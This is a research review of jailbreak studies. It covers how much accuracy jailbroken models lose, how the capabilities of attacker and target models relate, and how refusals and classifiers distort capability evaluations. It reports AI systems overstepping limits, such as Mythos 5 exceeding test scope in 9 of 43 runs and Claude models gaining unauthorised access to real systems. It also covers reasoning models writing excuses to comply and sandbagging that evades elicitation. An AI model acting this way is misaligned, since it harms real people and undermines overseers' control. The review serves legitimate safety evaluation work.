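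For most attacks, the tax changed little as the Llama models grew from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters. Harder questions made no consistent difference. The rewriting attack removed more than 80% of the 70B model's accuracy on the hardest competition problems, but it removed an even larger share on school maths.

### Why the loss is not inherent

Every successful jailbreak would come with some loss of accuracy if refusal training had damaged the model's underlying ability, since no jailbreak could restore it. The same would be true if getting past a refusal always disrupted the model's reasoning.

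The near-zero results rule out both explanations for these models. Cancelling the system prompt ended the refusals and restored the original accuracy, so the ability was intact and removing the refusal did not damage it. Similarly, after Nikolić and colleagues made Llama 3.1 8B refuse one topic, its accuracy on an unrelated one changed by less than three percentage points. Removing refusal by editing activations also lowers scores only slightly on most ordinary tests. The tax therefore probably comes from how a particular attack changes the prompt, for instance by rewriting the question, translating it or surrounding it with distracting text.

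The argument is weaker for real safety training, because the methods that lost the least accuracy exactly reversed what the researchers had done to cause the refusals. They used an instruction to cancel the instruction to refuse, or fine-tuning to undo the fine-tuning that caused refusals. Someone attacking a public model through its prompt cannot exactly reverse its safety training. In the test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which used the model's own safety training, accuracy still fell.

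### Twenty-eight jailbreaks on Claude models

Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic published a larger study in May 2026. Of their 28 jailbreaks, 19 hid the question in a cipher, and the rest used methods such as role-play, many-shot examples and adversarial suffixes. Most came from people experienced in attacking deployed safeguards, including entrants to Anthropic's bug bounty programme.

The researchers tested five Claude models with every jailbreak on five multiple-choice benchmarks of biological knowledge and reasoning. They ran the most capable model, Opus 4.6, both normally and with maximum thinking before it answered. The table shows the percentage of baseline accuracy each model lost, averaged over the jailbreaks and calculated from the reported accuracies.

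| Model | WMDP (biology knowledge) | ProtocolQA (lab methods) | VCT (virology) | CloningScenarios (planning DNA cloning) | GPQA Diamond (difficult science) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 33 | 30 | 32 | 31 | 39 | 33 |
| Sonnet 4 | 14 | 18 | 34 | 30 | 27 | 24 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 10 | 11 | 21 | 27 | 24 | 19 |
| Opus 4.5 | 7 | 6 | 11 | 17 | 18 | 12 |
| Opus 4.6 | 6 | 4 | 12 | 17 | 17 | 11 |
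| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 2 | 0 | 6 | 25 | 6 | 8 |

The average loss fell from 33.1% for Haiku 4.5 to 7.7% for Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking. Most of that 7.7% comes from the cloning test, and the average over the other four tests is 3.5%. On the cloning test, maximum thinking raised baseline accuracy from 75.8% to 97.0% and jailbroken accuracy from 62.7% to 73.2%, so the model lost a larger share of its ability. This test is also noisy. Its baseline scores are all multiples of 1/33, which suggests that it has only 33 questions, each worth about three percentage points.

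The strongest automated attack in the study, which targets the external classifier, cost Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking only 2% of its accuracy.

### Reasoning, recall and decoding

Jailbreaks hurt reasoning more than recall. Zhu and colleagues estimated how much reasoning a test needs by comparing a model's accuracy when answering directly with its accuracy under the best prompt, both without a jailbreak. The difference was 1 percentage point on WMDP and 25 on GPQA Diamond. Jailbreaks reduced accuracy by 12.0% on WMDP and 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, averaged over the models. The researchers suggest that a complicated jailbreak may use capacity the model needs for the question, causing small errors that build up over many steps of reasoning, but they did not test this.

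Five tests can only suggest a pattern. Reasoning improves scores more on ProtocolQA than on WMDP, yet models lost about the same share of accuracy on both. Reasoning helps less on the cloning test than on GPQA Diamond, but models lost more accuracy on the cloning test. Haiku 4.5 shows almost no pattern, losing at least 30% of its accuracy on every test.

The likely reason is that Haiku 4.5 often could not decode the question, so it failed before it could start reasoning. Zhu and colleagues checked transcripts of three models answering GPQA Diamond questions and found that decoding success correlated strongly with accuracy (0.793). Jailbreaks that added more tokens to the prompt also tended to reduce accuracy more (a rank correlation of 0.69), but there was no clear effect from how unusual the added text was.

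Similar evidence exists for other developers' models. *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning* (2024) reports that weaker models in several families could not follow the harder encodings, and that scores on ordinary multiple-choice questions fell as the encodings became harder.

Zhu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Guo, Sleight and Roger, which found that models struggle to reason when they have to write in a cipher, even one they can translate accurately. A jailbreak that disguises only the question may therefore reduce a model's ability less than one that also requires a disguised answer.

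### Why the studies disagree about model size

Nikolić and colleagues found that the jailbreak tax was no lower for larger models, while Zhu and colleagues found that it was lower for more capable ones. The simplest explanation is that they tested different ranges of ability. Both used biology questions from WMDP, on which the largest Llama model had a baseline of 82.8% and Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the newer Claude models, had one of 82.2%. On this measure, the first study's range ends about where the second's begins. The Llama models also differed little in school maths, where the 405B version scored only 1.2 points higher than the 70B version. The tax may start to fall only at a level of ability that none of the Llama models had reached.

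The jailbreaks differed as well. Two thirds of those in the later study were ciphers, which preserve all the information in a question. More capable models can decode more of them, so their losses should be smaller. Several attacks in the earlier study used a language model to rewrite or translate the question, and if that removed a number, even a more capable model could not recover it. But the later study's non-cipher jailbreaks also caused much smaller losses after Haiku 4.5, mostly in single digits from Sonnet 4 onwards, so the large share of ciphers is not the only reason for its result.

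The two groups also treated missing answers differently. Suppose a model normally scores 80%, and under a jailbreak it answers only 60% of the questions but is still right on 80% of those. Nikolić and colleagues leave out the missing answers, so the tax is zero. Zhu and colleagues count accuracy over the whole test, so the score is 0.6 × 80% = 48%, a loss of 40% relative to the baseline. If weaker models more often respond to a strange prompt with a refusal or nonsense, the loss under the second method would be smaller for stronger models, even if the jailbreak never changed any model's accuracy on the questions it answered. Zhu and colleagues do not report how many of the errors were refusals or nonsense.

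The two studies use different baselines, which could hide or exaggerate a loss of ability. Nikolić and colleagues compared a jailbroken model with the original version, before it learned to refuse. Zhu and colleagues compared each model with and without the jailbreak, taking the best result from ten prompting strategies in each case. A user who tried only one prompt could see a larger loss, especially if the jailbreak worked badly with that prompt.

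A direct test would apply both sets of jailbreaks to both families of models and report attempt rate and conditional accuracy separately. Without such a test, the evidence that the loss is smaller in more capable models comes mainly from one developer's models. Zhu and colleagues expect the same pattern in other developers' models but did not test any.

### The burden of the disguise

Zhu and colleagues tested jailbreaks on harmless questions that the models would have answered anyway. The study therefore measures how much disguising a question reduces performance, but does not measure how well a model performs when it answers something it was trained to refuse. They assume that the losses on harmless questions carry over to harmful ones. Most of their jailbreaks also fail to get past current external classifiers.

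The assumption could be wrong if a model that has stopped refusing still performs below its ability. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024), for example, tested models as agents, which use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. In some harmful tasks, GPT-4o used the right tools but changed the content, for instance by writing a post that discouraged self-harm when the task was to encourage it. A scorer would record an incomplete task and no refusal, although the model was able to write the requested post. A test on harmless questions would miss this kind of loss.

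*AgentHarm* pairs each of its 110 basic harmful tasks with a harmless one on the same topic, and it simulates the tools so that nothing real happens. When jailbroken, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81.9% on the harmful tasks it did not refuse and 82% on the harmless ones. GPT-4o scored 84.2% and 89.9%, a loss of about 6 percentage points. The results suggest that removing a refusal can leave nearly all of a model's ability available for harmful work. However, Andriushchenko and colleagues used only one jailbreak for this comparison, and they describe the tasks as relatively easy.

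Zhu and colleagues found much larger losses in a preliminary test on agents. They gave 30 open-ended biology tasks to a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6, which scored 58.6% without a jailbreak. Nine jailbreaks reduced the score by an average of 40%, compared with 8–15% for the same model on multiple-choice questions. A helpful-only model doesn't refuse requests, so this loss too comes from the way jailbreaks disguise the task.

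At first, the agent decoded its instructions once and did the rest of the work in plain text. An external monitor would have caught this, so the researchers tried to make the agent keep using the cipher as it worked. It did so in only 28% to 77% of its turns, depending on the cipher. One simple cipher reduced the score by 1.7%, while a jailbreak based on repeated examples reduced it by 75.6%. The true reduction could be smaller than 40% if a more skilled attacker adapted the jailbreaks better, or larger if a stricter monitor forced the agent to use the cipher throughout.

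The two agent results are compatible. *AgentHarm* used short tasks and a jailbreak that left the request readable, whereas most of the jailbreaks in the later study disguised the request and made the model work through that disguise for a long time.

### Getting an answer and improving it

Several of these experiments combine a jailbreak with ordinary prompting, so they provide some evidence on whether jailbreaking is a form of elicitation. If the two had the same effect, better prompting should add little after a successful jailbreak.

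Zhu and colleagues added ten prompting strategies to the jailbreaks, and no single strategy was best in most cases. Using only one would have understated the remaining ability by several percentage points for most jailbreaks. Getting an answer and improving it are therefore separable steps. An attacker with a working jailbreak still has to elicit the model's best answers, which is the same work an evaluator does with a model that never refused.

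*AgentHarm* has more direct evidence, because the models it tested did refuse. Andriushchenko and colleagues tried a common prompting method that asks an agent to alternate between reasoning and action. Without a jailbreak, the method raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusal rate from 85.2% to 93.2% and cut its score on harmful tasks from 13.5% to 6.6%. With a jailbreak, it raised the score from 68.7% to 73.1%. A prompt meant to improve an agent's work can thus strengthen refusal, which is hard to explain if refusal and poor performance are the same obstacle. The 4.4-point gain is small, though, and part of it came from fewer refusals.

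Together, the studies show the two effects that make up a double dissociation. Cancelling a system prompt made a Llama model attempt more questions but didn't change its accuracy on the ones it attempted. Better prompts raised Claude models' accuracy on GPQA Diamond by an average of 25 points, on questions that gave them little reason to refuse. But the two effects come from different models and different questions, and the Llama model's refusals were artificial. Showing both effects in one model, on the same questions, would be much stronger evidence that jailbreaking and elicitation overcome different obstacles.

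Ciphers make the separation less clear because the model has to decode the request, and a prompt that improves decoding helps both to deliver the request and to get a better answer. Of the ten strategies, telling the model to decode the whole question before answering was most often the best for Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking, in 34% of cases. For Haiku 4.5, simply asking for the answer was the most successful strategy, perhaps because the weaker model could not use more elaborate instructions.

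Jailbroken scores also distort comparisons between models, because they depend on how well each model decodes the disguised question. Without a jailbreak, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking scored 82.2% and 89.9% on the WMDP biology questions, a difference of 7.7 points. Averaged over the jailbreaks, they scored 55.1% and 87.8%, a difference of 32.7 points. Haiku 4.5 lost 27.1 points and Opus 4.6 lost 2.1, so the jailbroken scores overstate the difference in their biology knowledge.

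## Whether more capable models are easier to jailbreak

If one mechanism makes a model both good at following difficult prompts and easy to jailbreak, vulnerability and ability should rise together across models. Some results fit this prediction. Only a model that can decode a cipher can answer a request written in it, and larger models in the Claude 2.0 family needed fewer examples before a many-shot jailbreak worked. But a more capable model usually also has more parameters, more training data and a developer with more money for safety work, and any of these could change its vulnerability. For example, if a developer doubles its safety budget with every release, its best models could be the hardest to jailbreak even if ability has no effect on refusal.

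"Easier to jailbreak" can mean that a model answers harmful requests more often or that its answers are more useful. A weak model may try to answer a harmful request but produce nothing useful, and a test that requires detailed answers will count this as resistance. Stronger Claude models lose less accuracy under a jailbreak, so an attacker who succeeds against one gets more useful answers.

Across the leading models, capability alone poorly predicts resistance to jailbreaks. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on testing at the UK AI Security Institute, Davies (2025) reports an R² of 0.097 between capability scores and resistance, so capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation. Testers eventually jailbroke every model, but for some the time needed rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. Davies attributes such gains to engineering effort, not greater intelligence.

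### The gap between attacker and target

*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) found a much closer relationship by measuring the attacker's ability as well as the target's. The researchers had language models attack other language models, so they could score both on the same test. They used four published methods in which the attacking model writes the prompts, with strategies such as role-play, emotional appeals and requests spread over several turns. In each of more than 600 attacker-target pairs, the attacker had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests.

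Safety-trained models usually refuse to help with such attacks, so Panfilov and colleagues fine-tuned the 22 attacking models on close to 1,500 harmful examples to remove their refusals. They then measured the models' ability again using MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

Attackers' average success rose almost linearly with their MMLU-Pro scores, with a rank correlation above 0.84. More capable targets were harder to jailbreak. The highest success rate any attacker achieved against a target fell gradually as the target's MMLU-Pro score approached the strongest attacker's score of about 62%, then fell rapidly once the target's score exceeded it.

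To describe this, the researchers converted each score p to its log odds, logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)), and defined the capability gap as

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

They fitted a line for each target. With the median values, which leave out the targets that fitted poorly, the line is

logit(success rate) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

If an attacker scores 62% and a target scores 75%, their log odds are 0.49 and 1.10, a gap of −0.61. The right-hand side is then −1.84, which corresponds to a success rate of 14%. The table gives the results of the same calculation for other targets.

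| Target's MMLU-Pro score | Gap for an attacker at 62% | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.34 | 82% |
| 45% | 0.69 | 60% |
| 62% | 0 | 31% |
| 75% | −0.61 | 14% |
| 85% | −1.25 | 5% |

A curve fitted only to Qwen 2.5 targets also came close to the results for closed reasoning models from Google and OpenAI, all of which were more capable than any attacker in the study.

Four early Llama models were far more resistant to jailbreaking than their scores predicted. Panfilov and colleagues excluded them when they calculated that a target's score explained 83% of the variation in its vulnerability. They suspect that heavy safety training made these models resistant. The Llama 2 models sometimes refuse harmless requests, and Llama 3 8B appears to have been trained against attacks. Later Llama models followed the general trend.

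Differences between the two groups of models may explain why the 83% figure is so much higher than the one-tenth that Davies reports. Panfilov and colleagues included targets with as few as 1 billion parameters, so their targets varied widely in ability. They also gave every target the same safety instructions. Frontier models differ less in ability and more in the safeguards around them, so safeguards should explain more of the difference in how easily they are jailbroken.

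### Why much of the skill is the attacker's

The evidence on how an attacker's capability affects jailbreaking is stronger than the evidence on how a target's capability does. When several attackers try the same target, its size, training data and safety training stay the same, so none of these can explain why one attacker does better than another. These can all differ when one attacker tries several targets, which makes the effect of the target's capability hard to isolate. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that the computing power spent on safety training might measure a target's defences better than MMLU-Pro does, but developers rarely publish that figure.

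Whether these jailbreaks work therefore depends largely on the attacker's ability. A model that looks secure against a weak attacker can look vulnerable to a strong one, even though its knowledge and the way it refuses haven't changed.

The attacker's skill seems to lie more in writing prompts than in judging the results. Replacing the model that graded each attempt made little difference when attackers had 25 attempts, although a better grader helped pick the best single prompt. Attack success correlated most strongly with scores on the social-science parts of MMLU-Pro, such as psychology, and Panfilov and colleagues speculate that good attackers draw on persuasion. But the correlations were high for nearly every subject, since capable models do well at most things.

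Elicitation also depends on the skill of whoever does it. Greenblatt and colleagues found that demonstrations from a weaker model often left a password-locked model well short of its full ability. A useful comparison would have the same attacking models write prompts that raise a target's score on harmless maths problems. The target has no reason to refuse these problems, so a weak prompt-writer might still help a much stronger target. If elicitation kept working when the target was too far ahead of the attacker for jailbreaks to succeed, that would be evidence against jailbreaking and elicitation sharing a mechanism.

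Panfilov and colleagues also use the formula to forecast how often human red-teamers will succeed against future models, assuming that a person would score 89.8% on MMLU-Pro. The predicted success rate is 31% against an equally capable model, 11% against one that scores 95% and 2% against one that scores 98%. Because the formula measures the capability gap in log odds, raising a model's score from 95% to 98% widens the gap as much as raising it from 50% to 72%, so a few mislabelled questions could change the forecast considerably. The forecast also assumes that attacks won't improve, although they found that better methods work across larger gaps.

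### Models that differ only by chance

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) held size and safety effort constant across 150 models of 1 billion parameters each. They used 25 data recipes, each a particular choice of sources and filtering for the pretraining text. They pretrained three models on each recipe, changing only the seed, the number that fixes a model's random starting weights and the order in which it sees the text. They then gave each of these 75 models the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order each time.

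They then collected 20 replies from every model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and recorded how often each model did not refuse. For each pair of models, they calculated how closely these rates agreed across prompts, correcting for the noise from using only 20 replies.

| What the two models share | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same data recipe, but different runs | 0.811 |
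| Neither | 0.779 |

Two copies of a model from the same pretraining run are thus vulnerable to almost the same jailbreaks. A new run on the same data noticeably changes which jailbreaks work, and new data changes this only a little more. Even when Chang and colleagues repeated one run from its original seed, tiny differences in how the hardware carried out the calculations lowered the correlation to 0.844.

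The data recipe accounted for 49% of the variance in how often models were jailbroken overall, the pretraining run for 32%, and the order of the safety examples for 19%. The recipe estimate is imprecise (95% interval: 12% to 70%). Even so, a study that compared one model from each of two recipes would probably measure the combined effects of data and chance. Such a comparison ranked the two recipes in the wrong order 23.4% of the time.

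These results make it hard to explain a model's vulnerability by its ability alone. The models are the same size and had the same safety training, yet the same attack template worked best on both models in only 27% of pairs from separate training runs on the same data. When the order of safety examples changed, the same template worked best on both in 67% of pairs.

Chance affects ordinary ability as well as jailbreaks, and may affect both in the same way. Chang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models trained from different seeds had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary tests but answered some individual questions differently. In one older family of language models, changing the pretraining seed affected the answers less than changing the fine-tuning seed did, the opposite of the pattern for jailbreaks. But those models had no safety training and their tasks were different. Researchers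 could make a fairer comparison by giving the 150 models ordinary questions and calculating the same three correlations for correct answers. If the correlations were similar to those for jailbreaks, the jailbreak pattern would be one case of a general fact about training.

The study also counts any reply that is not a refusal, even if it would help no one. Its automatic judge missed many refusals, and checking its labels against human ones lowered the average non-refusal rate from 52.8% to 27.8%. For the four models whose replies the researchers labelled by hand, copies of one run still agreed more closely than different runs did.

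### When training in maths weakens refusal

A more direct way to study the link is to raise one model's ability and measure how its refusals change. Yong and Bach compared ordinary safety-trained models with versions given further training in written reasoning, mostly on mathematics, science or code. Without any jailbreak, the original models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of 313 harmful requests, while the reasoning versions did so for 60–95%. The threshold for a harmful answer was low (2 on a scale from 1 to 5), but that alone can't explain the increase.

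*Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) describes how some of these models produced reasoning that justified complying. A model might note that a request was illegal, then assume that the user was a security professional or was writing fiction, although the request mentioned neither. Such reasoning appeared in roughly 20–60% of the harmful answers, so it only partly explains why the models complied. The models could still recognise harm. When asked to classify the same requests, they labelled 95–99% of them unsafe.

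To test whether the excuses affected the outcome, the researchers stopped one model after each excuse and had it write a different sentence in its place. The excuses had raised an internal signal of compliance by 3.1 on average and lowered a signal of perceived harm by 2.9, while the replacement sentences changed them by −0.2 and 0.1, respectively. Strengthening the harm signal after an excuse also brought back refusals. This agrees with Zhao and colleagues' finding that a model can represent a request as harmful without refusing it, though here the harm signal weakened as the reasoning went on.

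Training for ability can therefore act as a jailbreak, which supports the view that jailbreaking and capability elicitation share routes of access. But a model need not become easier to jailbreak as its reasoning improves. Yong and Bach retrained one 7-billion-parameter model on 1,000 science and maths examples plus 50 examples of safety reasoning. The new version refused over 95% of harmful requests and did as well as the original on tests of maths and difficult science. It still wrote excuses for complying in about 37% of the cases where its final answer was safe, but no longer acted on them.

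Fifty examples were enough to separate better reasoning from weaker refusal, so the two probably did not come from a single change. More likely, refusal weakened because the training rewarded full answers to every problem and included nothing that called for a refusal. Earlier studies cited by Yong and Bach also found that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusal in models that do not reason at length, so refusal can weaken without a gain in reasoning ability.

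More reasoning can make a model safer. In the capability-gap study, the closed reasoning models were among the hardest targets. FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation that tests commercial models, reports that higher reasoning settings generally make models harder to jailbreak, because a model has more opportunity to detect a manipulative prompt. Whether more reasoning makes a model safer or less safe seems to depend on whether the developer trained it to use its reasoning for safety.

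### Flagship models in public tests

Public rankings allow a rough comparison of models near the frontier. The largest differences between models come from FAR.AI's July 2026 test, which Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI Security Leaderboard*. They assembled attacks from 67 building blocks, most of them adapted from public sources, and tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by an experienced red-teamer. They called an attack universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas covering weapons and cyberattacks.

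| System | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The last two costs are statistical lower bounds because the search found no attack. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), cautions that the figures measure how hard an attack is to find with FAR.AI's tools, not what anyone would pay for it.

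All four were flagship models in the same month, so a difference of more than a hundredfold in cost is hard to attribute to ability. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had no universal jailbreaks, and neither did their successors, so the developer mattered more than the generation. Grok 4.5 had none in biology, where expert attacks had found 10 in Grok 4.3, but it had at least as many as Grok 4.3 in each of the other four areas. Safety work aimed at biology might produce that pattern, but a general increase in ability would not obviously improve resistance in only one area.

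The expert results also qualify the forecast about human red-teamers. One person's 500 attacks were fixed in advance and not adjusted to any target, yet 385 of them were universal against Grok 4.5. Evidently, an attacker can succeed without outwitting the model in conversation. FAR.AI left out methods that adapt to a target's replies, so its test does not measure the capability gap. For the same reason, the two systems that withstood the attacks may be less secure against an attacker who adapts.

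Three AI graders decided whether each attack had worked. To count as a success, a reply had to comply, address the request and contain at least half of the harmful details on a checklist. Compared with human labels, the graders missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failures, so the counts of successful attacks are more likely to be too low than too high. The human labellers were not weapons experts, and they checked whether an answer was specific enough for an expert to assess, not whether it was correct.

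Newer models also differ in how easily they are jailbroken. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* estimates the chance that a single attempt will get past a system's safeguards. In its chemical weapons test of 54 models, the estimate was 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, in reports published a day apart in November 2026. Chance differences between training runs might explain part of this gap, though nobody has repeated the study of 150 small models with frontier models.

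The index that Artificial Analysis launched in December 2026 counts harmful answers but also tests whether models answer harmless requests, so a model that refuses everything does not get a perfect score. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) explains that the index combines four public tests with a new test of whether models still refuse under common adversarial techniques.

### The model's refusals and the classifiers around it

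The comparisons between commercial systems don't show how vulnerable the models themselves are. Timm and colleagues sent their attacks through each developer's public interface, where external classifiers may have stopped some of them. Suppose one system's model complies with 40% of attacks, but a classifier blocks 95% of those answers, so 2% of attacks succeed. Another system has no classifier, and its model complies with 2% of attacks. The two systems would tie in a ranking, although the first model is 20 times as likely to comply.

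Both the 40% and the 2% matter for judging whether ability makes a model easier to jailbreak, though an attacker or a regulator may care only about the 2%. FAR.AI's announcement credits the strongest results to more than a year of investment in layered defences, which suggests that classifiers and other monitors were responsible for much of that success. The weaker systems also had refusal training. Without a jailbreak, every model refused almost all the requests about chemical weapons and explosives, and classed them as harmful when asked.

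Tests of open-weight models come closer to measuring the model's own refusals, because anyone can run such a model without its developer's classifiers. In December 2026 the testing company Arena published results for 15 of them working as agents in a sandbox with no internet access. *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news outlet 凤凰网科技, gives the main figures. Arena took 735 dangerous requests from real conversations and ran each one five times per model. Compliance averaged about 15%, but ranged from 3.6% for Inkling 2 Small to 44.2% for MiniMax M3.1 Flash. Both names suggest lighter versions of a model, so size is unlikely to explain the difference.

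When Arena counted a request as successful if the model complied in any of the five runs, the average success rate rose to 28.8%. It would have risen to 56% if every request had the same 15% chance of succeeding on each run. The models therefore complied repeatedly with some requests and almost never with others. The same uneven difficulty shapes the curves for repeated jailbreak attempts. In 29.5% of cases, a model used its tools before it refused, which would be missed by a test based only on the final reply.

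Artificial Analysis discusses refusals by the model and refusals by the service separately in its launch article. Recording this distinction is useful but not sufficient, because if a classifier blocks a request before it reaches the main model, nobody learns how that model would have answered. A refusal recorded for Fable 5 could also come from Opus 4.8, which answers some flagged queries in its place.

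Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, so comparing them would hold capability constant. Testers with access to both could run the same attacks on each, in the areas where only Fable 5 has safeguards. If Mythos 5 resisted the attacks as well as Fable 5 did, most of the protection would come from the model's own refusals. If attacks that failed on Fable 5 succeeded on Mythos 5, the protection would come from the safeguards around the model.

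## What the relationship means for capability tests

A developer testing how much a model could help someone build a weapon has to choose which version to test. The version it plans to release will refuse many of the questions. If that version refuses 80% of them and gets 60% of the rest right, it scores 0.2 × 60% = 12%, although it might score 60% if it answered everything. If the developer's danger threshold is 50%, the model looks safe because of refusals that a jailbreak or a little fine-tuning could remove.

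Refusals also distort comparisons between versions. If the next version refuses only half of the questions and is just as accurate on the rest, its score rises to 30%, which looks like a gain in ability. If it refuses 90% but gets 80% of the rest right, its score falls to 8% even though its answers are more accurate.

### Testing without refusals or safeguards

Anthropic avoids this problem by running some of its tests on a helpful-only model. One of them tests whether an AI agent can run an online influence campaign without human help. The system card for Claude Opus 5, which reports the model's test results, states that the helpful-only version fell well short of the ability needed and that the fully trained version refused. The helpful-only result is evidence that the model can't do the job, which the refusal alone would not have shown.

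In the card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic again reports influence test results for a helpful-only version, and separately reports how the released model handled malicious coding requests. Refusal also depends on the product. In both cards, the models handled harmful requests better on Anthropic's chat site, where a system prompt adds safety instructions.

An outside tester without a helpful-only model may use a jailbreak instead, but only a high score is conclusive. If the danger threshold is 50% and the jailbroken model scores 65%, it has the ability. If it scores 35%, the jailbreak itself may have lowered the score, since some attacks barely reduce a model's accuracy and others remove most of it. Because this loss of accuracy, called the jailbreak tax, can be so small, a developer can't rely on it to protect the public.

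Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes switching off external safeguards as standard practice in cybersecurity tests. The model can still refuse, so it is not helpful-only, but the test has one less protection against causing harm. The UK AI Security Institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with the safeguards off and internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer enables internet access by default. In four other incidents, testers told Claude models they were in a simulation, but a faulty set-up connected the models to the open internet, and they gained unauthorised access to real systems.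 Testers who remove safeguards to get an accurate score therefore have to isolate the test more carefully.

### When an elicited score is an upper bound

An elicited score alone is only a lower bound on capability. A developer who argues that a model is too weak to be dangerous needs an upper bound, a level that the model will not exceed in use. Redwood Research describes what must be true for an elicited score to serve as an upper bound.

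Part of the task is to limit what people could do with the model, for instance by jailbreaking it or building tools around it. The developer uses a red team at least as capable as those people. In Redwood Research's example, 100 full-time contractors stand in for lone terrorists, who would probably be fewer and less skilled. No red team can stand in for everyone who might improve a model once its weights are public.

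The developer also has to set an upper limit on what the model might do if real use brought out an ability it hadn't shown in tests. A skilled red team doesn't settle this, because the model may hold back for reasons the team can't see. Any such limit applies only while conditions stay the same, so the developer has to repeat the tests as elicitation methods improve.

One way to set the second limit is to prompt a helpful-only model. The developer lists the behaviours that might lower the model's score, shows that helpful-only training removes most of them, and argues that the rest are unlikely. Such training can miss sandbagging aimed at a few important tests, so the developer needs separate evidence against it, such as signs that the model cannot think of the strategy or that its scores follow the same trend as those of earlier models. Redwood Research thought that then-current models could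 not sandbag so selectively, but that evidence weakens as models improve. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its own safety argument that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

The other way is to fine-tune the model on the dangerous task, using some problems for training and others for the test. The resulting score is close to an upper bound if three conditions hold:

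- A model that would hold back on the test also holds back on the training problems.
- The training penalises the model for holding back.
- The training removes the behaviour that it penalises.

Redwood Research gives an example of how the first condition can fail, using ten dangerous tasks, five for training and five for testing. If the model holds back only on a task about collusion, and that task is in the test set, the training does not address that behavior.

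Poor demonstrations break the second condition. Fine-tuning rewards a model for matching the answers it sees, so a model that could write better answers isn't rewarded for doing so. Even good human answers can teach a method that doesn't suit the model. On RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did. A model trained to work as people do might perform worse than one that uses its own methods.

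The third condition fails when there is too little training. Expert demonstrations are expensive, and a handful may not be enough, although a single one restored full performance in some sandbagging models. If a model rarely holds back, those cases add little to its training error, so training may not remove the behavior. Reinforcement learning also can't reward a model's best strategy if the model never tries it. People can sometimes fix this by telling the model which strategy to try and checking that it does.

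Defences against jailbreaks could make fine-tuning less reliable too. Redwood Research suspects that developers train models to refuse even when an attacker has written the start of the reply, and that this teaches the models to notice text they did not write. Such a model could do its best on human-written training answers and still hold back when it writes its own. Switching between human and model text at irregular points in the demonstrations would make it harder for the model to tell them apart.

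Redwood Research worries more about ordinary failures, such as unsuitable or too few demonstrations, than about models that deliberately interfere with their own training. It favours testing each elicitation method on models known to have a hidden ability, such as password-locked models. These tests can confirm that a method recovers the ability only up to a level that someone has already observed.

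### METR's guidelines

METR's March 2024 guidelines take a more practical approach. They are part of an example protocol for measuring risks from autonomous AI systems, but METR suggests they could help with any test that depends on a model's capabilities. The tester starts with basic elicitation, looks at how the model fails, and then works on the failures that further effort might fix, as PulseAugur's *METR releases guidelines for eliciting AI model capabilities and risks* outlines.

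Because the guidelines class refusals as spurious failures, a tester has to remove them or adjust the score for them. METR warns that this can overstate capability if some of the failures were real. Suppose a model completes 40 of 100 tasks, and the tester attributes 25 of the 60 failures to refusals and software faults. Counting all 25 as successes gives a score of 65. If the model would have completed only 15 of them without the refusals and faults, the correct score is 55. With a helpful-only model and working software, the tester can rerun the 25 tasks and see how many succeed.

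### Inability and safeguards

A developer can argue that a model is safe because it lacks the ability to do serious harm, or because safeguards will stop people from using that ability. The refusing model's 12% score supports neither argument. The inability argument depends on the highest score anyone could plausibly get, so the tests should exclude refusals and classifiers. For the safeguards argument, the developer can assume that the model is fully capable, but has to measure how often attackers get past the protections and what resources they need to do it.

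Measurements of capabilities and of safeguards also go out of date in different ways. A model with fixed weights keeps the same capabilities, although someone may find a better way to elicit them. Developers can change its safeguards at any time. In August 2026, Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% because they were catching too many harmless questions (Constantin, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). It kept the blocks on work with both peaceful and harmful uses, such as virology and toxicology. After the change, earlier measurements of the biology safeguards no longer described the product.

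Safeguards can also fail without anyone noticing. Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 report that it had overlooked a gap in its classifiers for eleven months. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company then retroactively raised its rating of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, though to no higher than "low". If the rating had rested only on the model's inability to help with such weapons, the gap in the classifiers would not have affected it.

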